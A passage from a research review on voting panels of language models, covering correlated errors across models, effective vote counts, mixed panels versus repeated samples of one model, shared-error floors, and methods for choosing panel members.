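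All three methods combine only labels. Kohli argues that the same limit applies to votes weighted by calibrated confidence, but he did not test this. A member's confidence can vary between questions, so it may contain information that a fixed weight does not.

### Similar correlations, different results

A panel at Amazon had a similar number of effective votes but outscored every member. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) ran seven models with three prompts each, which gave them 21 voters. Each voter judged whether 12,726 product descriptions supported a claim about the product, contradicted it or left it open. The mean correlation between the voters' errors was 0.36, which makes the panel worth about 2.6 independent votes. The majority was right on 95.2% of the items, compared with 92.1% for the best single voter and 88.0% for the average one.

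The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, a much larger difference than Kohli found. But each family in the Amazon study contained only one model, so 0.53 is the correlation of a model with itself under another prompt. The result is therefore more direct evidence for mixing models than for mixing companies. With three votes, three different models averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

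The researchers' method of setting the correct answers favours the panel. Software gave every item a label when it generated the description, and the researchers accepted that label without human review if the panel's majority matched it, as happened for 89% of the labels. On these items the majority is always counted as right, and any member that disagreed is counted as wrong. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12, from which Scarinci and colleagues estimate that about 2.1% of all the final labels are wrong.

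Correcting those labels would lower the panel's score by about 2 points. The best voter's score would fall by the same amount if it had made the same errors, but would rise by about 2 points if it had been right each time the panel was wrong. The panel's true lead could therefore range from slightly below zero to 3 points.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which let wrong answers win the vote even on questions that some models had answered correctly.

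Lower correlation between members does not necessarily remove many shared errors, because the members' own error rates matter as well. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both do so is:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

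If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this joint rate to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it more, to 6.8%.

Measurements are consistent with this arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A less correlated partner can help little or not at all if it is also less accurate.

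### Hard questions and contested answers

If some questions are much harder than others, models will tend to fail on the same ones, so their errors will correlate even if the models have nothing else in common. To test this, Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed. When he shuffled each model's errors among MNLI items of similar difficulty, the mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. In the simulation of independent voting, sorting the items into three levels of difficulty explained 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall, and ten levels explained 13.5%. On the other datasets, ten levels explained more, up to about a third.

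Ten human labels drawn at random for each item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. Since the draws for each item were independent, the shortfall from ten comes entirely from differences between items. On MNLI, this shortfall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, far below the models' correlation.

These checks rule out difficulty for people as the main explanation, but not difficulty for language models, because wrong answers to a question that people find easy and all models find hard still count as shared errors. This distinction doesn't matter for deciding whether to trust a panel, since the models are wrong on the same questions either way.

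In forecasting, the questions themselves can make models' errors strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But if three well-calibrated forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three are off by 80 percentage points in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable when outcomes are uncertain. The human figures also come from earlier research on different questions.

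Another objection is that some of the errors in Kohli's study may not be errors. The right answer on the language-inference datasets is whatever most annotators chose, and people often disagree about such sentences. Of the 51 MNLI items that every model got wrong, 36 were in the most disputed third of the dataset, and on 22 no label had the support of half the annotators. On average, 35% of the annotators chose the panel's "wrong" answer.

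Kohli therefore also compared the full spread of the models' votes with the spread of human labels, without treating either as correct. The mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 1, grew from 0.19 on the least disputed third of the items to 0.35 on the most disputed third. This shows that the models fail to reproduce human disagreement, but it does not show that their majority is wrong on disputed items. Two other results are stronger evidence against the objection. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where the right answers do not depend on a poll of annotators, they were worth 1.99.

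### Why effective votes do not predict a vote's accuracy

The formula for effective votes uses only correlations between pairs of models, but the outcome of a vote depends on how many models are wrong at once. In the invented example below, two panels of three models answer 20 yes-or-no questions. Every model is wrong on 6 questions, and the two models in every pair are both wrong on 3. Both panels therefore have a pairwise correlation of 0.29 and are worth 1.9 effective votes.

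| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 3 questions | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 9 questions |
| Exactly one wrong | 9 questions | 0 |
| None wrong | 8 questions | 11 questions |
| Majority right | 85% | 55% |

Every model in both panels is right 70% of the time, but voting raises accuracy to 85% in panel A and lowers it to 55% in panel B. In panel A, the shared errors are concentrated on a few questions, which the vote gets wrong, and the vote corrects all the other errors. The shared errors in panel B are spread out so that every error is part of a wrong majority.

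The nine-model panel shows the same mismatch between effective votes and accuracy on a smaller scale. It had its fewest effective votes on RewardBench, but also its highest accuracy and its smallest shortfall from independent voting. Kohli's shortfall figures do not depend on the formula, because he simulated the votes. Effective votes are useful as a warning that a large panel contains much less evidence than its size suggests, but an operator has to score the vote on labelled questions to know how accurate it will be.

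### Why different models share errors

The proposed causes of shared mistakes are overlapping training data, similar training methods and the use of one model's output to train another. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers outside the companies that develop the models can rarely change one of these factors without changing the others.

Training methods are among the best-supported explanations for why models make the same mistakes. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then usually tune it to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues compared a version of Falcon3 with Llama 3.1 and Mistral models of similar size before and after this tuning. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose from 0.04 to 0.17 for the pair with Llama and from 0.02 to 0.16 for the pair with Mistral. Across the leaderboard, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among tuned models than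 among base models. The researchers suggest that developers use similar instruction data, in which case shared data would explain part of the effect.

Using a different architecture seems to help less. Most language models are transformers, but Falcon3 also has a version built on an alternative called Mamba. Among the base models, the two Falcon3 versions were more similar to each other (0.06) than either was to Llama or Mistral. This suggests that training data matters more than architecture, but the comparison covers only a few models.

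There is little direct evidence that models inherit errors from one another's output. Tieman and Markou list learning from other models' output among the likely reasons current models are similar, but they describe the list as their intuition. In the near-identical pair on Helm, one model may have learned from the other, or both may be products built on the same model.

The shared errors seem to arise at least partly before models put their answers into words. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between probes (0.28) as between the models' written verdicts (0.25). However, the probes learned from labelled claims, which may have added some correlation.

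Some shared errors reflect answering habits rather than gaps in knowledge. In Kohli's study, the nine models chose "contradiction" too readily, which accounted for 51% of the MNLI items they all got wrong. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether models tend to get questions that need the same knowledge right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern apart from overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter and not the question. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a weaker one remained without it. Rotating the options is an easy way to check for a letter preference before concluding that two models lack the same facts.

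The hardest finding to explain is that more accurate models agree more in their mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so difficulty does not appear to be the cause. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may choose the closer ones more often. Mistakes in the tests could also contribute. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the most accurate models will all give the true answer, and their agreement will count as a shared error.

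Newer models may behave differently from those in the leaderboard studies, which date from 2025, and those in the nine-model panel, which included models as old as GPT-4o. Tieman and Markou's September 2026 study covers more recent models and still finds more shared wrong answers than chance would produce. No comparable measurement appears to exist for the strongest models released since then, so it is unknown whether agreement on wrong answers has continued to rise with accuracy.

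## When a vote of different models beats copies of one model

Errors are correlated across different models, but they are usually more correlated across repeated samples from one model. Mixing models can therefore help even when they share many mistakes. How much it helps depends on what the panel is compared with. Researchers compare it with its average member, its best member, or repeated samples of one model.

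Suppose models A, B and C answer 80%, 70% and 60% of questions correctly, and a vote of the three answers 77% correctly. The vote is 7 points better than the average member and 3 points worse than the best. If a vote over repeated samples of C reaches 62% and one over repeated samples of A reaches 82%, the mixed panel beats copies of C by 15 points and loses to copies of A by 5. A claim that mixing works therefore means little unless it states what the panel is compared with.

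### Three comparisons

The members' average performance is the right baseline for an operator who would otherwise pick a model at random. Averaging the members' probabilities never gives a higher squared error than the members' own average, but a vote can be less accurate than the members are on average if enough of their errors fall on questions where most of them give the same wrong answer.

Beating the best member is much harder. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* splits the gain from combining models into answers that the combination rescues and answers that it damages. For three models and a rule that needs two right answers, the split is:

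gain over the best member = P(best wrong, other two right) − P(best right, other two wrong)

If the best of three models is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is only as accurate as the best model alone. The vote corrects the best model's wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.75² = 5.6% of questions and overturns its right answer on 0.9 × 0.25² = 5.6%. If the two weaker models were each right 70% of the time, the vote would be about 3 percentage points less accurate than the best model.

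Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, scored every possible three-model panel from pools of 20 to 30 models. The panel's vote beat its best member in 9.95% of panels on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, in 4.68% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and in 0.61% on MuSiQue, which asks open-ended questions about supplied documents. Voting replaced correct answers with wrong ones about three or four times as often as it did the reverse.

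An operator has to choose the best member before using it, and may choose wrongly. Kim therefore also chose the best member on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. The share of panels that beat it rose, but only to 16.15%, 12.81% and 3.42%. The scoring rule was strict, since a single right answer lost even if the two wrong answers differed from each other. But most panels combined models of unequal strength, and Kohli's nine-model panel also at best matched its strongest member.

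Comparing a mixed panel with repeated samples of one model comes closest to isolating the effect of mixing, because both sides can use the same number of runs. The result still depends on which model supplies the samples and how the system merges them. A second study, *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026), tested a language model that reads candidate answers and writes a final one. The table shows how often it was right on 200 questions, with candidates from three weaker models or three stronger ones.

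| Candidates shown | Weaker models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One answer, shown once | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One answer, repeated three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| One answer from each of three models | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The three weaker models appear to raise the score by 2.7 points compared with repeating one answer three times, but to lower it by 3.7 points compared with showing one answer once. The model that merged the answers would therefore have done better without the weaker models. The three stronger models helped by every measure. The repeated answers were exact copies, so they lacked the variation of fresh samples.

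### Four answers against 32 samples

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared repeated sampling with a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered each problem once without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer became the panel's answer. The seven benchmarks included AIME-2024 and AIME-2025, two 30-problem editions of an American mathematics competition.

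The average correlation between members' errors was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for three Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for models from different families. By the formula for effective votes, four members would be worth 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 independent votes respectively. Most of the improvement comes from using different models, even from the same family. On three of the five benchmarks behind these averages, the Qwen models' errors were slightly less correlated than those of models from different families.

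On AIME-2024, the four-model panel solved 70.0% of problems with four answers. A vote of 32 samples from Qwen3-235B solved 43.3%, and sampling had stopped helping after about eight. But Qwen3-235B was a weak choice of model to copy. In a separate test by Liu, a vote of 12 samples per problem from DeepSeek-V3.2 did much better. The table compares the panel with 12 samples from each of the two models.

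| Benchmark | Problems | Four-model panel | Copies of Qwen3-235B | Copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 70.0% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 43.3% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 674 | 73.4% | 65.4% | 72.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 97.3% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 36.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |
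| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 45.8% | 43.8% | 42.5% |

The panel beats the better set of copies on six of the seven benchmarks, but usually by less than 4 points. It leads by only two problems on AIME-2024 and loses by three problems on AIME-2025. Copies of Claude or Kimi might have done better than either set of copies, since removing either model from the panel cut its AIME-2024 score to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%.

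Liu also used the panel to choose among 12 candidate answers from one model, Qwen3-235B. On AIME-2024, choosing by the panel's agreement scored 56.7%, picking a right answer whenever Qwen3-235B had produced one. A vote among the candidates scored 36.7%, and Qwen3-235B scored 30.0% when it rated its own candidates. The test used the same candidates for each method but did not control for the ability of the models doing the choosing. If the other panel members solve more problems than Qwen3-235B does, they will also recognise more right answers, whether or not their errors are less correlated.

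A control with matched accuracy deals with this objection. Liu compared the average result of single-model panels, formed from each of four models, with the average result of mixed panels of the same size drawn from those four models. Average member accuracy was therefore the same for both kinds of panel. On AIME-2024, the mixed panels scored higher by 13.3 points with two members, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four. On AIME-2025 and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points.

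The drop in error correlation follows the same pattern. Using different model families instead of copies of one model reduced it from 0.76 to 0.41 on AIME-2024, but only from 0.67 to 0.56 on AIME-2025 and from 0.60 to 0.46 on GPQA. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that mixing models helps to the extent that it makes their errors less correlated. The control shows the benefit over copying a randomly chosen member, but someone who already knew the best member would copy that one instead.

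On AIME-2024, panels made by repeatedly sampling one model were less accurate than mixed panels, but their level of agreement better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Liu describes this as better calibration, but the measure is of discrimination, or how well agreement ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. One likely reason for the difference is that mixed panels get their extra questions right by narrow margins, so agreement is about as low on these verdicts as on their narrow mistakes. An operator who wants the most right answers may therefore prefer a mixed panel, while one who mainly needs to decide which answers to check may do better with repeated samples.

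### Predicting the result from three numbers

Liu's study also contains a formula for how often a panel will be right. It needs the members' mean accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the chance s that a wrong member gives the common wrong answer, the one that other wrong members also tend to give. The calculation imagines each question as follows:

1. The question has a difficulty p, the chance that any one member answers it correctly. Over all questions, p averages a and follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.
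2. The correlation ρ determines how much p varies. If ρ is 0, every question is equally hard. If ρ is close to 1, nearly every question is either easy for all members or hard for all of them.
3. Each member is independently right with probability p. A wrong member gives the common wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that nobody else gives.

The shared-error floor is the share of questions on which every member gives the same wrong answer. No rule based on agreement can detect these errors, because the panel looks as certain as it can be. For M members, all of them must be wrong and all must give the common wrong answer:

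floor = sᴹ × (1 − a)k/k × ((1 − a)k + 1)/(k + 1) × … × ((1 − a)k + M − 1)/(k + M − 1), where k = 1/ρ − 1

For four members with a = 0.6, ρ = 0.47 and s = 0.5, k is 1.128. The first fraction, 0.4, is the chance that one member is wrong. The second, 0.68, is the chance that another member is wrong given that the first one is. The next two rise to 0.78 and 0.84 because each further failure makes it more likely that the question is hard. The product of all four fractions, 0.179, is the chance that every member is wrong. Multiplying it by 0.5⁴ gives a floor of about 1.1%. If the errors were independent, the floor would be 0.4⁴ × 0.5⁴, or 0.16%, so correlation makes unanimous mistakes about seven times as common in this example.

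The same assumptions determine the vote's accuracy. Liu's formula resolves every tie in favor of the right answer, which overstates the accuracy of a panel of four, so the table also shows the accuracy when ties are broken at random.

| Error correlation | Vote accuracy, ties to the right answer | Vote accuracy, random tie-breaks | Shared-error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 90% | 80% | 0.16% |
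| 0.47 (different families) | 75% | 68% | 1.1% |
| 0.68 (one model resampled) | 69% | 65% | 1.6% |

When each member is right 60% of the time, replacing copies of one model with models from different families gains about 6 points under the first rule and 3.5 under the second. Even a mixed panel still does far worse than independent voters would.

Across the seven benchmarks, the predicted accuracy of Liu's panel was off by 2.8 points on average and the predicted floor by 0.9 points. The largest errors were on AIME-2024, where the formula predicted 75.6% and the actual accuracy was 70.0%, and on AIME-2025, where it predicted 53.1% and the actual accuracy was 43.3%. Samples of 30 problems could produce errors of that size by chance, and the generous treatment of ties may also contribute. Liu did not adjust the formula to fit the results, but measuring a, ρ and s requires questions with known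 answers, ideally a few hundred.

The assumption of a single common wrong answer is too simple for some tests. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, it predicted a floor of 41%, but the true floor was 14%. Liu's refined version allows several popular wrong answers, with shares s₁, s₂ and so on, and replaces sᴹ with s₁ᴹ + s₂ᴹ + …. This version predicts a floor of 15.5%, and it is the source of the accuracy and floor errors given above.

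For three or more models, the correlation between pairs does not determine how often the whole panel fails, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Liu gets a definite answer only by assuming a beta distribution. Chen tested a formula based on a different distribution and found that it worked for pairs but grew less accurate as the panel grew. For 67 models on MATH-500, it predicted that all would fail on 2.1% of problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. Liu's formula has passed its tests on panels of up to six models, but those tests are little evidence that it works for panels of dozens.

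### When a unanimous panel is wrong

The measured floors of Liu's four-model panel vary widely between benchmarks. The table also shows how often the panel was unanimous and how often its unanimous answers were right.

| Benchmark | Shared-error floor | Unanimous on | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 | 0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| AIME-2025 | 0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
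| GSM8K | 1.4% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.0% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

Even if the models rarely all make the same error, their unanimous answers can be unreliable when they rarely agree. On GPQA, the four models agreed on only 26 of the 198 questions, and six of those answers, almost a quarter, were wrong. On the two AIME tests, every unanimous answer was correct, but there were only 16 in total.

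Liu found that two of the six GPQA errors were correct answers in a form the grading software did not accept. Counting them as right raises the accuracy of unanimous answers from 77% to 85%. In each of the other four, the models went wrong for the same reason. In one, every model gave an energy per mole where the official answer gave the same quantity per gram. In another, every model linked a faint absorption line to the kind of source that textbooks usually associate with it.

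The panel scored about 37% overall on GPQA, far below the best single model in Chen's tests, which answered 84.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, the best score was still 77%. On MMLU-Pro, Liu's panel scored 45.8%, whereas Chen measured 85.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the panel's four members, on a sample of 200 questions. The gap also appears in mathematics. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, report that GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model than Qwen3-235B, reached 90% on AIME-2025 by voting over many of its own samples, compared with 43.3% for Liu's panel.

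Something in the set-up evidently made the models perform well below their usual level. Liu states that the software matched answer letters on GPQA, but the answers quoted from the six errors are in words and numbers, so the models may not have seen the options. The grader may also have rejected many more correct answers. A stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.8 still scored only 35.9% on GPQA when choosing among Qwen3-235B's candidates, although the grader would have accepted at least one candidate for 53% of the questions.

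This makes the size of the science floor uncertain, because a grader that rejects the same right answer from all four models records a shared error that none of them made. It is also unclear whether mixing models would help as much if the members performed normally. The comparison between the panel and copies is less affected, since the same grader scored both, but members that are right 85% of the time leave fewer errors for a vote to correct.

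### The case for copies of the best model

The argument against mixing different models began as a reply to mixture-of-agents, a method in which several models each write a response and another model combines the responses into one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that the method, using only open models, scored higher than GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an automatic judge compares a system's responses with GPT-4's.

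Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the gain came from using different models. They kept the model that combined the responses, but replaced the six models that wrote them with six samples from the strongest, WizardLM-2-8x22B. This version, called Self-MoA, had a win rate of 65.7%, against 59.1% for the mixed version. On their own, the six models had averaged 37.3% and the best had scored 53.1%, so the mixed version beat its best member but lost to combined samples from that member. The earlier study had reported 65.1% for a mixed version with an extra round of combining, so more processing can apparently make up for weaker responses.

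Li and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off between quality and diversity. Adding different models makes the responses more varied, but it usually also adds weaker models. They built about 70 combinations from three small models at different temperature settings and tested each on general knowledge, code and mathematics. They measured quality as the members' average accuracy and diversity as the number of effectively distinct responses the members produced. Both improved the final answer, but raising quality by one standard deviation helped 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as raising diversity by one standard deviation, depending on the test.

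Mixing different models beat using copies of one model in a few cases. When the questions came from all three subjects and each model was strongest in one of them, two of the 13 mixtures beat copies of the best overall model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. In another experiment, the researchers combined 30 samples from one model, then added a second model. Adding one of similar accuracy raised the score by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

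These results come from a system in which a language model rewrites the candidates, so they may not apply to a vote. Chen tested votes and found the same pattern. Across all 455 three-model panels drawn from 15 models, the vote scored an average of 10 points below the best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on a set of easier tests. Chen then chose six models of similar accuracy, between 74% and 86.5%, and compared three-model panels with three samples of the best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the copies. The mixed panels scored 2.7 points higher on average and won in all 60 random splits of the data. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more strongly correlated, the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

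Sampling the best model repeatedly also improves accuracy less than it once did. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that taking up to 20 samples from Gemini 2.5 models improved accuracy by only 0.4% on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, and 1.6% on MATH-500. When a strong model gives the same answer nearly every time, voting rarely changes the result. On such tests, the choice is between a mixed panel and a single call to the best model, which costs much less than either kind of panel.

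### When mixing pays

The results are consistent once we account for the members' relative strength. Panels of unequally strong models usually do worse than their best member, while panels of similarly strong models often score a few points higher than copies of their best member. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* reaches a similar conclusion for pairs of models with weighted votes. The raw correlation between two models' errors explained at most 9% of the variation in how much combining them helped. After adjustment for the models' accuracy, the correlation explained 67% on the main test, and the most stable predictions also used the accuracy gap.

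Forecasting is a favourable case for mixing models, because the models in Mantic's tests had similar scores. On a scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, mixing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding Mantic's own model, whose forecasts differed more, gained about 2.7 points. However, Aitchison and colleagues allowed at most three samples from any one model, so their search for the best five-sample panel could not choose five copies of the best model.

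A weaker model can still help if its vote has the right weight. Suppose a strong model answers a question correctly 40% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time. Taking more samples from it makes the vote more likely to settle on the wrong answer. A weaker model gives the right answer 35% of the time, that same wrong answer 10% of the time, and spreads the rest across other answers. If the strong model supplies 70% of the votes and the weaker one 30%, the right answer gets 38.5% of the votes and the wrong one 34.5%, so the weaker model corrects the error even though it is usually wrong on this question.

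Komiyama and colleagues found a case on AIME-2025 where combining different models beats sampling one model repeatedly. With unlimited samples, GPT-OSS-20B would score 90.0% and the weaker Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 would score 73.0%, but a weighted combination of the two would reach 93.3%. That gain is one problem out of 30, and finding the best weights required knowing the correct answers. When the researchers learned weights on AIME-2024 and applied them to AIME-2025, the combination matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 three-model panels and did worse in the other 59.

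The example also depends on the weaker model spreading its errors across different wrong answers. If it gave the wrong answer 30% of the time instead of 10%, the wrong answer would win by 40.5% to 38.5%. An answer to an AIME problem can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so mistakes can vary widely, whereas a multiple-choice question has only a few options, so mistakes coincide more often. This may partly explain why Liu's largest gain in the matched comparison came on AIME-2024, though AIME-2025 has the same format and showed almost no gain.

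It can be hard to know in advance which model is best to sample repeatedly. Li and colleagues tested two small models that scored 66.2% and 66.4% on a general-knowledge test. Combining six samples from the first gave 69.0%, six from the second gave 71.3%, and three from each gave 70.7%. An operator could not have predicted from the 0.2-point difference between the models that copies of the second would do best. The mixture scored only 0.6 points lower and did not require choosing between them. Liu also argues for mixed panels because operators rarely know in advance which member is best, while conceding that the vote does not beat the best member when the models' strengths are very unequal.

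It is hardest to tell which model is best when the models are close in accuracy, which is also when mixing them loses the least accuracy. Suppose two models are right 80% and 75% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.47. The weaker model would score higher in about one in five trials of 30 questions, but in less than 1% of trials of 500 questions.

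## Choosing which models to put on the panel

An operator with 12 models available and a budget for five can form 792 different panels. Picking the five models that are most accurate on questions with known answers works poorly because strong models tend to fail on the same questions, so the later picks add little to the first.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) tested this rule with 12 models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Each question was turned into two true-or-false questions, one proposing the right answer and the other a wrong answer. The four most accurate models were all from OpenAI. The best of them, GPT-5-chat, was wrong on 17.1% of the questions. The top two together were wrong on 17.2%, the top three on 17.4% and the top four on 17.3%, so adding the other three models to GPT-5-chat did not reduce the error rate.

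Turkmen and colleagues prove that taking the most accurate models is the best possible choice if the models' errors are independent. The rule therefore fails only because models share errors. Shared errors also set a floor that no number of models can break through. If every model has accuracy a, and every pair is equally correlated, even an unlimited panel with the best possible combining rule is wrong at the rate:

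floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) ÷ √r)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is the correlation between the hidden scores assumed to determine whether each model is right or wrong. This correlation is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. With a = 80% and r = 0.55, the average on MedMCQA, the floor is 12.8%. Choosing less similar models, with r = 0.40, would lower the floor to 9.2%.

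### Choosing each model for the information it adds

The alternative that Turkmen and colleagues propose uses mutual information, the amount by which the models' answers reduce uncertainty about the right answer. The unit is the bit. A true-or-false question has one bit of uncertainty when both answers are equally likely. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every candidate on the same questions with known answers.
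2. Start the panel with the most informative model, which is normally the most accurate.
3. For each remaining model, calculate how much information its answers add to those of the panel so far.
4. Add the model with the largest gain, and repeat step 3 until the budget runs out.

If the models' errors do not depend on whether the right answer is "true" or "false", the gain from a new model is:

gain = information about the right answer − overlap with the panel's answers + overlap with the panel's errors

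Shared errors are bad for a panel, but the overlap in answers overstates the damage they do. The last term has a plus sign because it corrects for this.

Suppose models A, B and C answer 85, 84 and 82 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. A and B are both wrong on 12 questions, while A and C are both wrong on only 5. The table shows how many bits of information B and C would each add to a panel that already includes A.

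| | Adding B | Adding C |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the right answer | 0.366 | 0.320 |
| Overlap with A's answers | −0.634 | −0.222 |
| Overlap with A's errors | +0.293 | +0.018 |
| Gain | 0.025 | 0.116 |

B is the second most accurate model, but C adds more than four times as much information as B does. A and B agree on 93 questions and are right on 87% of those, barely better than A's 85% alone. A and C agree on 77 questions and are right on 94% of them, so agreement with C helps to identify which of A's answers to trust. Neither pair is more accurate than A alone, because A's answer is still the better guess whenever the two disagree. C's extra information improves the combined answer once the panel includes further models that can settle the disagreements.

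The same thing happened on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where GPT-4.1 was right 85.0% of the time, GPT-4o 84.0% and Qwen3-235B 82.2%. The procedure picked Qwen3-235B second, although GPT-4o was more accurate. The panel's error rate stayed at 15.1% with two models, then fell to 14.4% with four and 14.1% with six. A panel of the six most accurate models had an error rate of 14.9%. On MedMCQA, a panel of five models chosen for added information was wrong on 16.3% of questions, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate.

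These gains are small, and part of the MMLU gain depends on how the baseline combines its answers. With a plain majority vote, the baseline of the six most accurate models was wrong on 14.5% of questions, which cuts the lead to 0.4 points. On film reviews, where the models were 92% to 96% accurate and made very similar errors, choosing carefully made almost no difference. The models had to answer in one word without reasoning, so the results may not apply to panels of models that reason first.

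### Why diversity alone can lower accuracy

Turkmen and colleagues also tried the formula without its last term, a version that penalises all agreement. In a typical run on MedMCQA, the second model it selected was Llama-3.1-8B, the least accurate of the 12 at 66%, and the third was GPT-4.1-nano, at 67%. A majority vote of three models chosen this way was wrong on 23.1% of questions, compared with 17.2% for the three most accurate models.

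Weak models look diverse because many measures of diversity count errors as diversity. One measure in Kim's audit, strict diversity, is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. It equals twice their average error rate minus the share of questions that both get wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and never fail together score 20%. Two models that are each right 60% of the time and fail together on 30% of questions score 50%, although they are less accurate and share more errors. Across the three-model panels in Kim's tests, strict diversity correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the members' average error rate, so choosing the panel with the highest strict diversity meant choosing the weakest models.

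*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight rules for selecting panels from 23 open models, using difficult science questions. Most deliberately chosen panels did worse than their best member, and often worse than panels chosen at random. On two of the three tests, the majority vote lost the most accuracy when the rule favoured models that made different errors or got different questions right.

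Choosing models that get different questions right did help when a router, a program that picks one model for each question, replaced the vote. A router can pick the only model that knows the answer, even though that answer would usually lose a vote.

Ignoring diversity can also give poor results. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) tested a system in which one model summarises the answers of others. Selecting models for accuracy worked poorly on the AIME mathematics competition. Selecting them for diversity worked poorly on MMLU-Pro, where the weaker models made the summary worse. A weaker model may also need a small weight. On the forensic tasks in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, the two most accurate models differed widely in accuracy, and combining them helped only when the weaker one had between a twelfth and a sixth of the total weight.

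### How many votes 32 models are worth

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) studied 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a much larger and newer panel than Kohli's nine models. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of the three language-inference datasets that Kohli used, with 100 human labels per item. The number of humans the panel was worth depended on what it was supposed to get right.

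| What the count measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, from right and wrong answers | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Human annotators who would match the spread of human labels equally well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Human annotators whose deviations from that spread would be equally varied | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The first row uses the usual formula for effective votes and counts only the most common human label as correct. The second row compares the full distribution of the models' votes with that of the human labels.

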